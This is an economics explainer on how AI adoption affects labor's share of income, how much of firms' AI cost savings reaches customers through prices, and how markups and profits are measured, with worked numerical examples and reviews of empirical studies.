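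Depreciation, which grows as firms buy AI hardware, now equals nearly 17 percent of GDI. If that share rose by one percentage point and workers kept the same fraction of the rest, compensation's share of GDI would fall by about 0.6 percentage points without making any owner richer. Giandrea and Sprague recommend subtracting depreciation when measuring how workers share in the output available for consumption, and including it when comparing pay with productivity. Subtracting it is the better choice for measuring household purchasing power.

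DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, subtract both depreciation and business taxes. By this measure, employees received 68.3 percent of net income in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s. They conclude that labor's share is within its historical range.

DiSalvo and York's own figures also support a less reassuring conclusion. In the late 1940s, another 18 percent of net income went to farmers and other self-employed people, and much of that was pay for their own work. Today the self-employed receive 9.1 percent. Profits, interest and rent have risen from 13 to 22.6 percent of net income, with more than half of the rise coming since 2000. DiSalvo and York subtract corporate income tax from profits but do not subtract personal income tax from wages. Adding the corporate tax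 back lowers labor's share to about 66 percent.

BEA includes in GDI the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, although no money changes hands. This imputed rent makes up 3.6 percent of GDI. Leaving it out would raise the compensation share in the second quarter from 50.4 to 52.3 percent. The BLS series already excludes it.

Stock-based pay distorts the measured labor share mainly through timing. Payroll records count shares as wages when they vest (when the employee gains full ownership) and most stock options when the employee exercises them. If an AI company grants an engineer $100,000 of shares and the price triples before they vest, the accounts record $300,000 of pay, years after some of the work. A stock market boom can therefore raise the measured labor share for a while. Options that qualify for special tax treatment usually never enter payroll records, which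 lowers the measured share. Even a correct total would not show who received the money, since the labor share counts a chief executive's pay and a cleaner's pay alike.

### Tariffs and the recent fall

Sales taxes and tariffs are part of the value of output, but neither workers nor owners receive them. When a government raises tariffs, the labor share falls automatically, and anyone who treats all non-labor income as capital income will count the tariff revenue as a gain for owners.

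Joel Prakken removed these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). The resulting share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022. It did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

If workers receive 61 percent of what remains after these taxes, each extra $1 of tariffs per $100 of output lowers the BLS share by about 0.6 points. The BLS share fell 1.4 percent, or about 0.8 points, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* data. By this rough calculation, tariffs alone would explain the fall if annual tariffs had risen by about $300 billion. That is a large increase, but possible given the recent surge in customs duties.

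Prakken's data end just before the latest drop in the BLS share, from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7 percent in the third. For tariffs to explain this drop, they would have had to rise by nearly another $400 billion a year within six months. Corporate profits, by contrast, rose by $590 billion at an annual rate over those two quarters, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Adjusting for tariffs therefore removes the fall between late 2022 and early 2026, but most of the fall since then probably remains.

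| Measure | Latest value | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BLS labor share | 52.7% (Q3 2026) | Government, nonprofits, farms, owner-occupied housing |
| Prakken's adjusted share | About 61% (Q1 2026) | Much the same, plus production taxes and tariffs |
| Employee pay in GDI | 50.4% (Q2 2026), reported 49.6% (Q3 2026) | Nothing |
| Employee pay in net income | 68.3% (Q2 2026) | Depreciation, production taxes, corporate income tax |

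### What automation does to the share

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model of automation in which production consists of many tasks. Machines can do some of them, and firms give a task to machines when that costs less than employing people. Workers do the rest. In the simplest version, each task receives a fixed and equal part of total spending, so the labor share is the fraction of tasks that workers do.

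Suppose workers do six of ten tasks and the labor share is 60 percent. If output is $50 an hour, pay is $30 an hour. Then AI becomes able to do one of the six tasks at half the cost of a worker.

Firms hand the task to AI, and the labor share falls to 50 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But AI also lowers costs, so firms can produce and sell more, which increases demand for the five tasks that people still do. This productivity effect raises pay, and the displaced workers move into those tasks. Since the labor share has fallen by a sixth, output per hour has to rise by a fifth, to $60, to keep pay at $30.

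Whether output rises that much depends on how easily firms can get more machines.

| | Labor share | Output per hour | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | $50.00 | $30.00 |
| AI does one task, unlimited machines at the same price | 50% | $68.92 | $34.46 |
| AI does one task, no additional machines | 50% | $52.51 | $26.25 |

If firms can buy as many machines as they want at the same price, they expand and compete for workers until higher pay has absorbed the cost saving. Pay rises 15 percent even though the labor share falls by ten points. If the number of machines is fixed, firms have to take machines away from other tasks, so output per hour rises only 5 percent and pay falls by an eighth. Shortages of chips and data centers put the economy between these two cases for now.

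The share can also rise while pay falls. If machines were plentiful and a government banned the AI system, workers would get their sixth task back. The labor share would return to 60 percent, and pay would drop from $34.46 to $30. This also happens when output per hour falls faster than pay. If output per hour fell from $50 to $45 and pay only from $30 to $28, the labor share would rise to 62 percent.

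The size of the fall depends on the assumption that spending on each task stays fixed. If AI halved the cost of one task from $10 to $5 and customers still bought the same amount of everything, total spending would drop from $100 to $95. Workers would still earn $50 for their five tasks, or 53 percent of the total. Prakken instead argues that AI agents can replace some workers almost perfectly, so as agents get cheaper, firms will buy so many more of them that total spending on agents rises. He therefore considers a falling labor share the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents.

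In the task model, a steady labor share does not show that firms are not automating, because workers can also gain new tasks, such as checking the AI's work or giving advice that clients could not previously afford. If workers gain one new task for each one that AI takes over, the labor share stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly offset automation in the United States from the late 1940s to the late 1980s, and that automation then outpaced new tasks.

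### Automation and market power look alike

The simple task model assumes that competition pushes prices down to marginal cost. When firms charge more than that, the labor share depends on the markup as well:

labor share = labor's output elasticity ÷ markup

Labor's output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1 percent more labor and changes nothing else. Labor's share of the value of the firm's output equals this elasticity divided by the markup, which is the ratio of price to marginal cost. If an extra hour of work costs the wage *w* and produces *m* more units, the marginal cost of a unit is *w* ÷ *m*, so at a price of *p* the markup is *p* × *m* ÷ *w*. The elasticity is *m* × hours ÷ output. The quotient is *w* × hours ÷ (*p* × output), or total pay divided by the value of output.

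When costs rise in proportion to output, the elasticity equals labor's share of the firm's costs. Before AI, the accounting practice spent $60 on staff out of $90 per tax return, an elasticity of 0.67. It charged $100, a markup of 1.11, so the labor share was 60 percent. With AI it spends $40 out of $72, an elasticity of 0.56. If the practice kept its markup at 1.11, it would charge $80 and the labor share would be 50 percent. If it still charges $100, the markup is 1.39 and the labor share is 40 percent. Automation and the higher markup each account for half of this 20-point fall.

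A tax practice that automated and kept its markup could have the same 50 percent labor share as one that never bought AI and raised its price from $100 to $120. Clients would pay $80 for a tax return at the first practice and $120 at the second. Telling the two cases apart requires data on prices and costs as well as the labor share.

The formula can also mislead when the AI supplier has the market power. If the supplier charges $20 per return, staff account for $40 of the practice's $90 in costs. The elasticity is then 0.44, while the practice's markup stays at 1.11. The labor share is 40 percent, and its whole fall looks like automation at the practice, even though the supplier's markup caused half of it. The formula also assumes that a firm can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. An employer with enough power to hold wages down can reduce the labor share without automating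 or raising prices.

### Did the fall begin before AI?

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the record-low labor share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, reduced hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending (Roytburg, *'I don't think there's a floor'*, 2026). But he expects new technology to concentrate profits in a few large firms, and he sees no reason why the labor share should stop falling at 50 percent.

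More than four-fifths of the decline since 2000 in the BLS measure of labor's share had occurred by the third quarter of 2024, when the share was about 54.5 percent and only a small minority of American firms used AI. Economists had proposed several causes long before ChatGPT. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, using data from more than 50 countries, attributed about half of the decline in the labor share to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Elsby and colleagues emphasized imports of parts and services that American workers used to produce. Robert Lawrence disagreed with the idea that capital was replacing labor. In his account, technology let each worker do the work of more people, so capital fell relative to the effective amount of labor, and the labor share fell because capital and labor are complements.

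AI could still be a cause of the latest decline in labor's share, which began earlier but has sped up. The share fell about 0.9 points a year between the third quarters of 2024 and 2026, compared with about 0.4 points a year over the previous two and a half decades. Tariffs could explain much of the decline in the first of those two years but probably not in the second. Scheid (2026) connects the falling share to rising productivity and attributes at least part of the productivity growth to AI. In nonfinancial corporations, productivity rose 5.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labor costs per unit of output fell 0.8 percent and profits per unit rose 18.7 percent, according to BLS. These changes could result from firms automating without cutting their prices, or from firms benefiting from higher oil prices while postponing hiring.

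AI may also reduce labor's share of gross income before it automates any tasks or replaces any workers. Chip designers and cloud companies earn large profits on the equipment that other firms buy for AI, and that equipment loses value quickly, which adds to depreciation. Both the profits and the depreciation lower labor's share.

Daco's account better explains the decline since 2000, but it is much less certain for the most recent drop of one percentage point, which took only six months. If AI automation caused that drop, the labor share should have fallen most in the industries that use AI most. Highfill and Samuels did find falling shares in such industries, but their data end in 2023.

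## How much of a cost cut becomes a price cut

In theory, how much of a firm's saving from AI reaches customers as a lower price depends on how many rivals the firm has, how many of them make the same saving, and how customers respond to price. In practice, it also seems to depend on whether costs are rising or falling.

The practice's most profitable price depends on only one of its costs, the marginal cost of preparing one more tax return. If AI lets the practice give up a spare office, its profit rises, but its marginal cost stays the same, so its most profitable price does too. A saving on overheads reaches clients only if the higher profit attracts new practices. The AI supplier's contract also affects marginal cost. If the supplier charged a flat monthly fee instead of $2 per return, the practice's marginal cost would fall by $20 instead of $18.

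### Four markets and one $18 saving

*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) derives pass-through for markets ranging from perfect competition to monopoly. Its results are for taxes, but they also apply to cost cuts because a $1 tax on each unit affects a seller's price just as a $1 rise in marginal cost does. In each case below, AI lowers the marginal cost of preparing a tax return from $90 to $72.

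Under perfect competition, many practices sell an identical service, and any of them can prepare more returns at the same cost. A practice that charges more than marginal cost loses its clients to a rival, so the price falls from $90 to $72 and clients get the whole $18. They get less if each additional return costs more than the last, as happens when qualified staff are scarce. Pass-through is then 1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity), where an elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 percent change in price. If the two elasticities are equal, clients get half of the saving, and the practices or their scarce staff get the rest.

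Even a monopoly cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose the practice is the only one in town. It loses 100 clients for every $1 it adds to its price, and at $110 it would have none, because they would all use software instead. Economists call this linear demand, because a graph of clients against price is a straight line. The practice's profit is

(price − cost) × 100 × ($110 − price)

which is highest when the price is halfway between the cost and $110. With a cost of $90 the best price is $100, and with a cost of $72 it is $91. The price falls by $9, or half of the saving, and the practice earns $36,100. If it had left the price at $100 it would have earned $28,000, and it would have earned the same $28,000 by cutting the price by the full $18.

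The answer is different if the elasticity of demand is constant. Suppose a 1 percent price increase loses the practice about 10 percent of its clients, whether it charges $80 or $100. The most profitable ratio of price to cost is then ε ÷ (ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity, or 10 ÷ 9. The price falls from $100 to $80, which is $2 more than the practice saved on each return. Because the ratio is fixed, profit per return shrinks from $10 to $8, and the practice makes up for it with more clients. It would need the capacity to serve about nine times as many, and real demand would almost certainly change shape before the price got that low.

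Most markets have a few competitors. Suppose *n* practices each decide how many returns to prepare, and the price settles where clients buy them all, which economists call Cournot competition. Clients pay *a* − *b* × (total returns). When a practice prepares one more return, it lowers the price of all its returns by *b*, so it expands until its margin, price minus marginal cost, equals *b* times the number of returns it prepares. Adding up this condition for all *n* practices gives

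price = (*a* + the sum of the practices' marginal costs) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If every practice saves $1 per return, the sum falls by *n* dollars and the price falls by *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars. If only one practice saves $1, the price falls by 1/(*n* + 1) dollars. With four practices and *a* at $140, the price starts at $100. It falls by $14.40 if all four save $18, and by $3.60 if only one does.

| Market | Price before | Price after | Pass-through | Clients' share of the total gain |
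|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition, constant costs | $90 | $72.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Monopoly, linear demand | $100 | $91.00 | 50% | 33% |
| Monopoly, constant-elasticity demand | $100 | $80.00 | 111% | 53% |
| Four practices, linear demand, all save | $100 | $85.60 | 80% | 67% |

The last column includes the gain to clients who buy only because the price fell. The monopoly with linear demand passes on half of its saving, but clients get only a third of the total gain ($13,050, compared with $26,100 for the practice), because the practice also profits from its new clients.

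Weyl and Fabinger's general formula covers all four cases. When marginal cost does not change with output and the intensity of competition does not change with the price, it simplifies to

pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + conduct × curvature)

Conduct is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a monopoly and 1/*n* for *n* practices competing as above. Curvature, which describes the shape of demand, is 1 for a straight line and −1/10 for the constant-elasticity example. When each extra dollar on the price loses the same percentage of clients, curvature is 0 and pass-through is 100 percent, regardless of how many sellers there are.

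A pass-through rate on its own is therefore weak evidence about competition. Before adopting AI, the two monopolies in the table had the same cost, price and markup, yet one cut its price by $9 and the other by $20. The curvature of demand is hard to estimate, but Weyl and Fabinger suggest that it depends on how much customers differ in what they will pay. Sellers of niche products, which a few people value very highly, would tend to pass on more of a cost cut than sellers of practical products that save everyone about the same amount of money. Basic tax preparation is probably closer to the practical kind.

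If the client is another firm, the pass-through rates multiply. When an accounting practice passes on 80 percent of its saving and its business client passes on 80 percent of what it receives, households get 64 percent of the original saving.

### Early adopters keep more

The four practices are unlikely to adopt AI at the same time. The table shows what happens as they adopt it one by one.

| Practices using AI | Price | Profit per return with AI | Profit per return without AI |
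|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | | $10.00 |
| 1 | $96.40 | $24.40 | $6.40 |
| 2 | $92.80 | $20.80 | $2.80 |
| 3 | $89.00 | $17.00 | Stops selling |
| 4 | $85.60 | $13.60 | |

The first practice to adopt AI keeps $14.40 of its $18 saving on each return and takes clients from its rivals. If each practice started with 100 returns, the first adopter now prepares 244, and its profit rises from $1,000 to almost $6,000. Once all four practices use AI, each keeps only $3.60 of the saving per return and earns about $1,850. Clients then save $14.40 per return, up from $3.60 when only one practice used AI, although the technology is the same.

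Prices and margins recorded while few firms use a technology can therefore be misleading. In this example, an economist who collected data when only the first firm had adopted the technology would see one very profitable firm and a price only 3.6 percent lower, although the market eventually passes on 80 percent of the saving.

But the saving might never spread to all four practices. With three adopters the price is $89, below the last practice's cost of $90. If that practice closes for good instead of adopting AI, clients get $11 of the $18 saving, because three competitors remain instead of four. If an early adopter's advantage comes from data or software that its rivals can't buy, the market may never get past the second row of the table.

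Widespread adoption can also let the AI supplier charge more. Once three practices use the tool, the fourth can't stay open without it, so it will pay a high fee. If the supplier raised the fee from $2 to $12 for all four practices, the price of a return would rise by $8, to $93.60. Clients would pay four-fifths of the fee increase, just as they received four-fifths of the saving. Competition among AI suppliers limits such increases.

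Stronger price competition can also lower product quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models firms that pay an AI provider to fine-tune its model on their own data. When price competition is stronger, these firms gain less from fine-tuning, so they do less of it and their products get worse. In the model, policies that encourage price competition benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, so they may stop helping as computing gets cheaper. Policies that encourage competition on quality always benefit consumers in the model. A price index that ignored the decline in quality would overstate consumers' gain from lower prices.

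### Measured pass-through

Economists usually measure pass-through in percentages. If the practice's cost falls by 20 percent, from $90 to $72, and it cuts its price by 20 percent, from $100 to $80, its percentage pass-through is 1, but the price falls by $20 for an $18 saving. Multiplying the percentage rate by the markup (the original price divided by the original cost) gives the rate in dollars, in this case 1 × 1.11.

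*International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices* (Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings, 2018) studies Belgian manufacturers from 1995 to 2007. Its data cover each firm's prices in Belgium, the prices of its domestic and foreign competitors, and the cost of its imported materials. Simply comparing prices with costs would be unreliable, because accounting data on costs are noisy and competitors react to each other's prices. The paper therefore uses changes in the price of imported materials to isolate changes in cost. Firms in the same industry buy from different countries, so these changes affect some firms much more than their rivals.

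When a firm's marginal cost fell by 10 percent and its competitors' prices stayed the same, it cut its price by about 6 percent on average. When its competitors cut their prices by 10 percent and its own cost stayed the same, it cut its price by 4 to 5 percent on average. Firms with fewer than 100 employees passed on nearly all of a change in their own costs and hardly reacted to competitors' prices. Larger firms, which made more than 60 percent of sales, passed on about half and reacted strongly to competitors' prices.

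These estimates imply that a cost cut shared by a whole industry passes through to prices almost fully. Suppose costs fall by 10 percent at every firm, and each firm changes its price by 0.6 of its own cost change plus 0.4 of its competitors' price change. Every firm first cuts its price by 6 percent. Because its competitors' prices have also fallen by 6 percent, each firm then cuts by another 2.4 percent, then by about 1 percent, and so on until prices have fallen by 10 percent.

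A cost cut is not fully passed on to prices when it goes mainly to large firms, because they keep about half of it and their small competitors have little reason to cut prices in response. In Belgium the large firms also imported the most, so changes in import costs were only partly passed on to prices. If large firms save more from AI than small ones, the Belgian estimates suggest that industry prices will fall less than average costs do.

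Evidence from India is less encouraging for buyers. Between 1989 and 1997 India cut tariffs by an average of 62 percentage points on the products its manufacturers sold and 24 points on the inputs they bought. De Loecker, Goldberg and colleagues (*Prices, Markups and Trade Reform*, 2012) estimated markups for about 1,400 products from price and quantity data, then divided each product's price by its markup to get its marginal cost. The tariff cuts lowered marginal costs by 31 percent on average, mostly through cheaper inputs. Prices fell by only 18 percent, and markups rose by 13 percent.

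Dividing the 18 percent fall in prices by the 31 percent fall in costs gives a pass-through of 58 percent. That is too high, because lower tariffs on finished goods also exposed Indian firms to more foreign competition, which by itself lowered prices by about 10 percent. De Loecker and colleagues estimated how a product's price moved with its own cost and found a pass-through of 31 to 41 percent, though the higher figure is imprecise. The median markup was 1.34, so a typical firm would have cut its price by roughly 40 to 55 paise for every rupee it saved per unit. A monopoly with linear demand would cut its price by 50 paise.

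The Indian data cover mainly medium and large firms, and large Belgian firms also kept about half of the savings when only their own costs fell. But India's tariff cuts lowered costs across whole industries, and the Belgian estimates imply nearly full pass-through in that case. Weaker competition behind India's high tariffs may explain why the Indian results differ. After allowing for changes in cost, foreign competition from a 10-point tariff cut lowered markups by about 4 percent on the products with the highest initial markups and by about 1 percent on the rest.

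The Indian estimates also cover only the years just after the reform, and they use factory prices instead of shop prices. Firms whose markups rose more were more likely to introduce new products, which may have benefited consumers later. Firms could likewise spend AI savings on better products before they lower prices, although they don't have to.

### Cost cuts and cost increases

The Belgian and Indian estimates and the theory all treat rising and falling costs alike. In the theory, the price depends only on current costs, so a cost cut followed by an equal increase should return the price to where it began.

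Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Goes Up May Not Come Down* using value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that firms collect at each stage of production. Finland cut the VAT on hairdressing from 22 to 8 percent in January 2007 and reversed the cut in January 2012. Beauty salons, a separate business in Finland, did not qualify, so the economists used them to estimate what would have happened to hairdressers without the tax changes.

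Hairdressers' prices responded twice as strongly to the tax increase as to the cut. A haircut that cost €30.50 including 22 percent tax would have cost €27 if hairdressers had passed on the whole cut. Suppose they passed on 40 percent of the cut and later 80 percent of the increase. The price would fall to €29.10 and then rise to €31.90, which is €1.40 more than before the cut, at the same tax rate. After the actual reversal, hairdressers' prices, markups and profits remained higher than those of beauty salons.

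Evidence from one small, labor-intensive trade in one country is limited, but the economists found the same asymmetry across all VAT changes in European Union countries between 1996 and 2015, and in every subset of countries, products and periods they examined. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, they estimate that ignoring the asymmetry would overstate the pass-through of a VAT cut by a factor of three on average. They also describe an earlier study of a large VAT cut for French restaurants, which found that most of the money became profit instead of higher wages, more jobs or more investment.

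*Prices rise faster than they fall* (Peltzman 2007, first appeared in 2000) found a related pattern in American data for 1978–1996. Prices rose quickly when input costs increased and fell more slowly when they decreased, and the pattern was no more common in industries dominated by a few firms. A slow price cut only delays households' gain, but in Finland hairdressers' clients were still paying more after the tax had returned to its old rate.

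The cost of changing prices could explain a delay. If inflation is 3 percent, a shop that should lower its prices by 3 percent can leave them alone for a year and reach the same real price. But Benzarti and colleagues point out that the asymmetry would then have disappeared within months, and it did not. They think customers' ideas of fairness are a likelier cause. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found in 1986 that people accept a price increase when a firm's costs rise, and do not resent a firm that keeps its price when its costs fall. In a later model, Erik Eyster and colleagues add that customers find it hard to infer a markup from a price, which gives firms a reason to tell customers about higher costs and keep quiet about lower ones.

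AI mostly lowers the costs of the firms that use it, so finance executives who expected to pass on 90 percent of a lasting oil price increase may pass on much less of an AI saving. Customers also have more trouble seeing the saving, because a change in how a firm prepares tax returns isn't public the way a VAT cut is. KPMG won a lower audit fee partly because it understood its auditor's costs, and few households understand the costs of the firms they buy from. But AI may lower some firms' costs far more than others', giving those firms a stronger reason to undercut their rivals than a VAT cut gives hairdressers, who all get the same saving.

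### When software sets prices

AI may also change how firms set prices. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, identifies pricing frictions and strategic interaction among firms as two ways AI could affect pass-through. A shop that changes price labels by hand may not bother to pass on a 2 percent saving, but software can do so within minutes, so small savings would reach buyers sooner. However, if rivals' software matches every price cut just as quickly, a cut wins few new customers, and each firm has less reason to make one.

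Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, simulated a market with two sellers that set their prices using Q-learning. In this trial-and-error method, a program keeps a table of how much profit each price brings in each situation and increasingly chooses the most profitable one. After 150,000 rounds of training, Tadigotla froze the tables and cut the sellers' costs from 1.00 to 0.70 per unit. In the version where both sellers could change prices every round and saw each other's latest prices, one seller's price fell by 56 percent of the cost cut and the other's by 44 percent. The sellers were identical, so the gap is probably due to chance, and on average they passed on about half of the cut.

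Under ordinary competition, each seller would have chosen its most profitable price given the other's, without considering future rounds. With the simulation's demand formula and price steps, both would then have cut their prices from 1.50 to 1.20, passing on the whole saving. Buyers were worse off than under this benchmark in all 16 versions of the market that Tadigotla ran. The versions differed in how old each seller's information about its rival was and how often sellers could change prices. The experiment was too imprecise to show whether outdated information matters more when sellers reprice slowly.

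High prices in simulations like this one do not prove that the programs learned to collude. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed earlier that Q-learning programs can arrive at high prices independently, but economists still disagree about whether to call that collusion. Tadigotla's programs also may not have finished learning. Prices were still changing late in the test in 882 of the 960 simulated markets, although programs that have finished learning can also cycle between prices.

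The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Tadigotla chose the demand and cost figures instead of estimating them from data, and tested only one size of cost cut for each seller. No AI provider is known to set prices with this kind of program, and providers offer volume discounts and charge different rates for input and output tokens. Prices could move only in steps of 0.15, so lowering a price by one step passed on half of the seller's saving, and lowering it by two steps passed on all of it. The averages of 44 and 56 percent therefore depend partly on the size of the steps.

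## Markups and profits as signs of capture

Economists can rarely observe pass-through directly, so they look for the higher markup and profit that a firm should have if it keeps a cost saving. Both are hard to interpret, because a firm that replaces staff with software can appear to have raised its markup when it hasn't, and profit figures combine rent with the ordinary return that investors need.

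### Estimating a markup from company accounts

The formula that links the labor share to the markup also works for any other input that a firm can adjust quickly and buys at the going price. Turned around, it gives what economists call the production approach:

markup = output elasticity × sales ÷ cost of the input

The input is usually cost of goods sold, an accounting category that covers the direct costs of what a firm sells, such as materials and production staff. It leaves out overheads such as marketing, research and head-office salaries. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million and cost of goods sold of $80 million, and its output grows by 0.85 percent when it uses 1 percent more of those inputs. Its markup is 0.85 × 100 ÷ 80, or 1.06.

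Sales and costs come from the accounts, but economists estimate the elasticity by comparing many firms. According to *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), Robert Hall introduced the approach in the 1980s. It needs no data on customers or competitors, so it can cover thousands of firms over decades. Its results have varied widely. Hall typically found markups between two and four in American industries, while later studies that also counted purchased materials mostly found much smaller ones.

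### The dispute over American markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) applied the method to American listed companies and found that the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. At those averages, a product that cost $100 to make would have sold for $121 in 1980 and $161 in 2016. The median markup did not change. About a third of the rise came from firms raising their own markups, and the rest came mainly from sales moving to firms whose markups were already high.

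Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) reran the calculation in a comment that shares the original article's title, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, and got a different result. The original code dropped every record that lacked a figure for capital or overheads, which removed 27 percent of the observations, and the article mentioned neither restriction. The overheads restriction matters more because companies that do not report overheads separately, which at times have included Ford, Delta and Citigroup, have lower estimated markups than other firms, and the gap has grown over time. Leaving them out makes the average markup rise faster.

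With those records restored, the average markup still reaches a similar level in 2016, but almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. Much of that increase is an accounting artifact, because the database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as cost of goods sold. Measured this way, the markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from slightly under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016, and the markups of existing firms fell on average.

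De Loecker and his colleagues replied in October 2025. Their abstract, reproduced by the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025) in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, attributes the new results to a few small drug companies that report costs but almost no sales. They argue that these firms distort the estimated elasticity for a whole manufacturing sector. Benkard and his colleagues then removed every drug company, which barely changed their results. They say the reply dropped only the drug companies with very low markups and kept those with very high ones. Even with that selection, according to himaginary's summary, markups rose only about half as much as in the original article.

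The critics have the stronger case, because their result holds without the disputed firms and they have published their code. However, some companies that do not report overheads separately may include them in cost of goods sold, which would make their markups look too low. That could justify dropping them, though Benkard and colleagues found no systematic problem with these companies' data. Both sides agree that sales have moved toward high-markup firms and that the highest markups have risen, although the critics find this rise to be about half as large.

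A shift toward high-markup firms does not necessarily hurt buyers. When the first of four accounting practices adopted AI, the price of a tax return fell from $100 to $96.40. That practice's cost per return fell to $72, so its markup rose from 1.11 to 1.34, while the markups of the other three fell to 1.07. The sales-weighted average markup rose from 1.11 to 1.22, even though every client paid less.

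Weighting by sales also exaggerates what buyers pay above cost, because a high markup raises a firm's sales. If two firms each spend $50 and one sells its product for $100 and the other for $50, the sales-weighted average markup is 1.67. But buyers paid $150 in total for goods that cost $100, a markup of 1.5. When Benkard and colleagues weighted firms by cost, they found little or no change in the average markup.

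### When software replaces staff

Automation affects both parts of the formula, so an economist who updates only one will find market power where there is none. A large accounting firm might have sales of $100 million, a cost of goods sold of $80 million, mostly for staff, and overheads of $8 million. Its owners could earn about $6 million by investing their money elsewhere at similar risk, so its full costs are about $94 million. If all these costs rise in proportion to output, the elasticity is 80 ÷ 94, or 0.85, and the markup is 1.0625.

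The firm then replaces staff who cost $20 million with software that costs the same amount, and records the software as overhead. Cost of goods sold falls from $80 million to $60 million. The elasticity falls to 0.6375 because the remaining staff account for a smaller share of total costs, and the markup is 0.6375 × 100 ÷ 60, which is still 1.0625. An economist who keeps using the old elasticity of 0.85 will calculate a markup of 1.42, and the firm will appear to have captured a large gain even though its total costs have not changed.

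De Loecker and his colleagues updated their elasticities using a moving five-year window, but they estimated a single elasticity for each broad sector. Suppose firms with a fifth of a sector's sales adopt the software and the estimated elasticity falls to the sector average of about 0.81. The adopters' markups then appear to be 1.35 and other firms' 1.01, although every firm's true markup is 1.06. The sector's average measured markup barely changes, but the highest measured markups rise. Differences in technology between firms could therefore explain some of the rise in top markups that both sides of the dispute accept.

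Fernald and colleagues describe the estimated markup as a residual, meaning whatever is left when the elasticity fails to explain a change in an input's share of sales. The residual can include market power, but also new technology, the cost of hiring and firing, an employer's power to hold down wages, and measurement error. They review studies that used the same data and estimation technique but disagreed about whether markups had risen sharply. Their results depended on whether the economists used labor or materials as the flexible input, and on how much they let elasticities differ between firms. Fernald and colleagues still consider the approach uniquely useful for covering a whole economy, but they want economists to report how much of the variation they assign to markups and how much to technology, and to check the results against evidence from customers' behavior.

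### Profit as a check

Profit is a useful check because it is net of software costs, wherever the firm records them. The table shows the accounting firm before it adopts AI and in three cases afterwards, always with sales of $100 million.

| | Gross margin | Operating margin | Profit after a charge for capital | Markup with old elasticity | True markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 12% | 6% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
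| Rents software for $20 million a year | 40% | 12% | 6% | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| Buys servers ($15 million depreciation, $5 million return on the money invested) | 40% | 17% | 6% | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| Gets the software almost free | 40% | 32% | 26% | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Gross margin, the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of goods sold, doubles in all three cases, so it is no more informative than the faulty markup. Operating margin also subtracts overheads and depreciation. It correctly shows no gain when the firm rents the software, but it rises when the firm buys servers, because accountants do not count the return that owners need on their money as a cost. Only economic profit, which is profit after a charge for capital, rises solely in the last case, where the firm has kept a saving.

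Operating margins also depend on how quickly a firm writes off its equipment. A firm that spreads the cost of $60 million of AI servers over six years records $10 million of depreciation a year. If the servers are obsolete after three years, the true cost is $20 million a year, and the firm will have overstated its profits by $10 million in each of those years.

In the table, the cost of software rises with output. If the firm instead paid $20 million a year for software however many clients it had, its marginal cost would fall and its true markup would rise to 1.35, but its profit would stay at 6 percent. A rise in the true markup can therefore cover fixed costs without raising profit.

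Much of the rise in markups that De Loecker and colleagues report seems to have covered fixed costs such as research and administration. They estimate that the average profit rate, after overheads and capital costs, rose from 1 percent of sales in 1980 to 8 percent in 2016. On a product with a marginal cost of $100, profit would have risen from roughly $1 to $13 while the price rose by $40, leaving about $28 of the increase to cover fixed costs. These figures are approximate because they apply averages to a single product. Fernald and colleagues distinguish "good" markups, which reward innovation, from "bad" ones, which come from barriers to entry, and point out that the production approach to estimating markups cannot separate them.

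### Record profits in 2026

U.S. corporate earnings were $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.37 percent of GDP (EconoTimes, *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP*, 2026). That is about twice the historic average (Tully, *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, 2026). Earnings grew 23 percent in a year, while nominal GDP grew 6 percent. The increase in earnings equaled about 44 percent of the increase in GDP.

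*Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) gives a lower figure for the same quarter. After-tax profits were 12.2 percent of GDP, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. The gap between 12.2 and 13.37 percent is nearly $400 billion a year and probably comes from two adjustments BEA makes to reported profits. It removes the gains firms make when their inventories rise in price, and it replaces the depreciation on tax returns with its own estimate of how much value equipment has lost. The adjusted figure is better for 2026 because higher oil prices raised the value of inventories that year.

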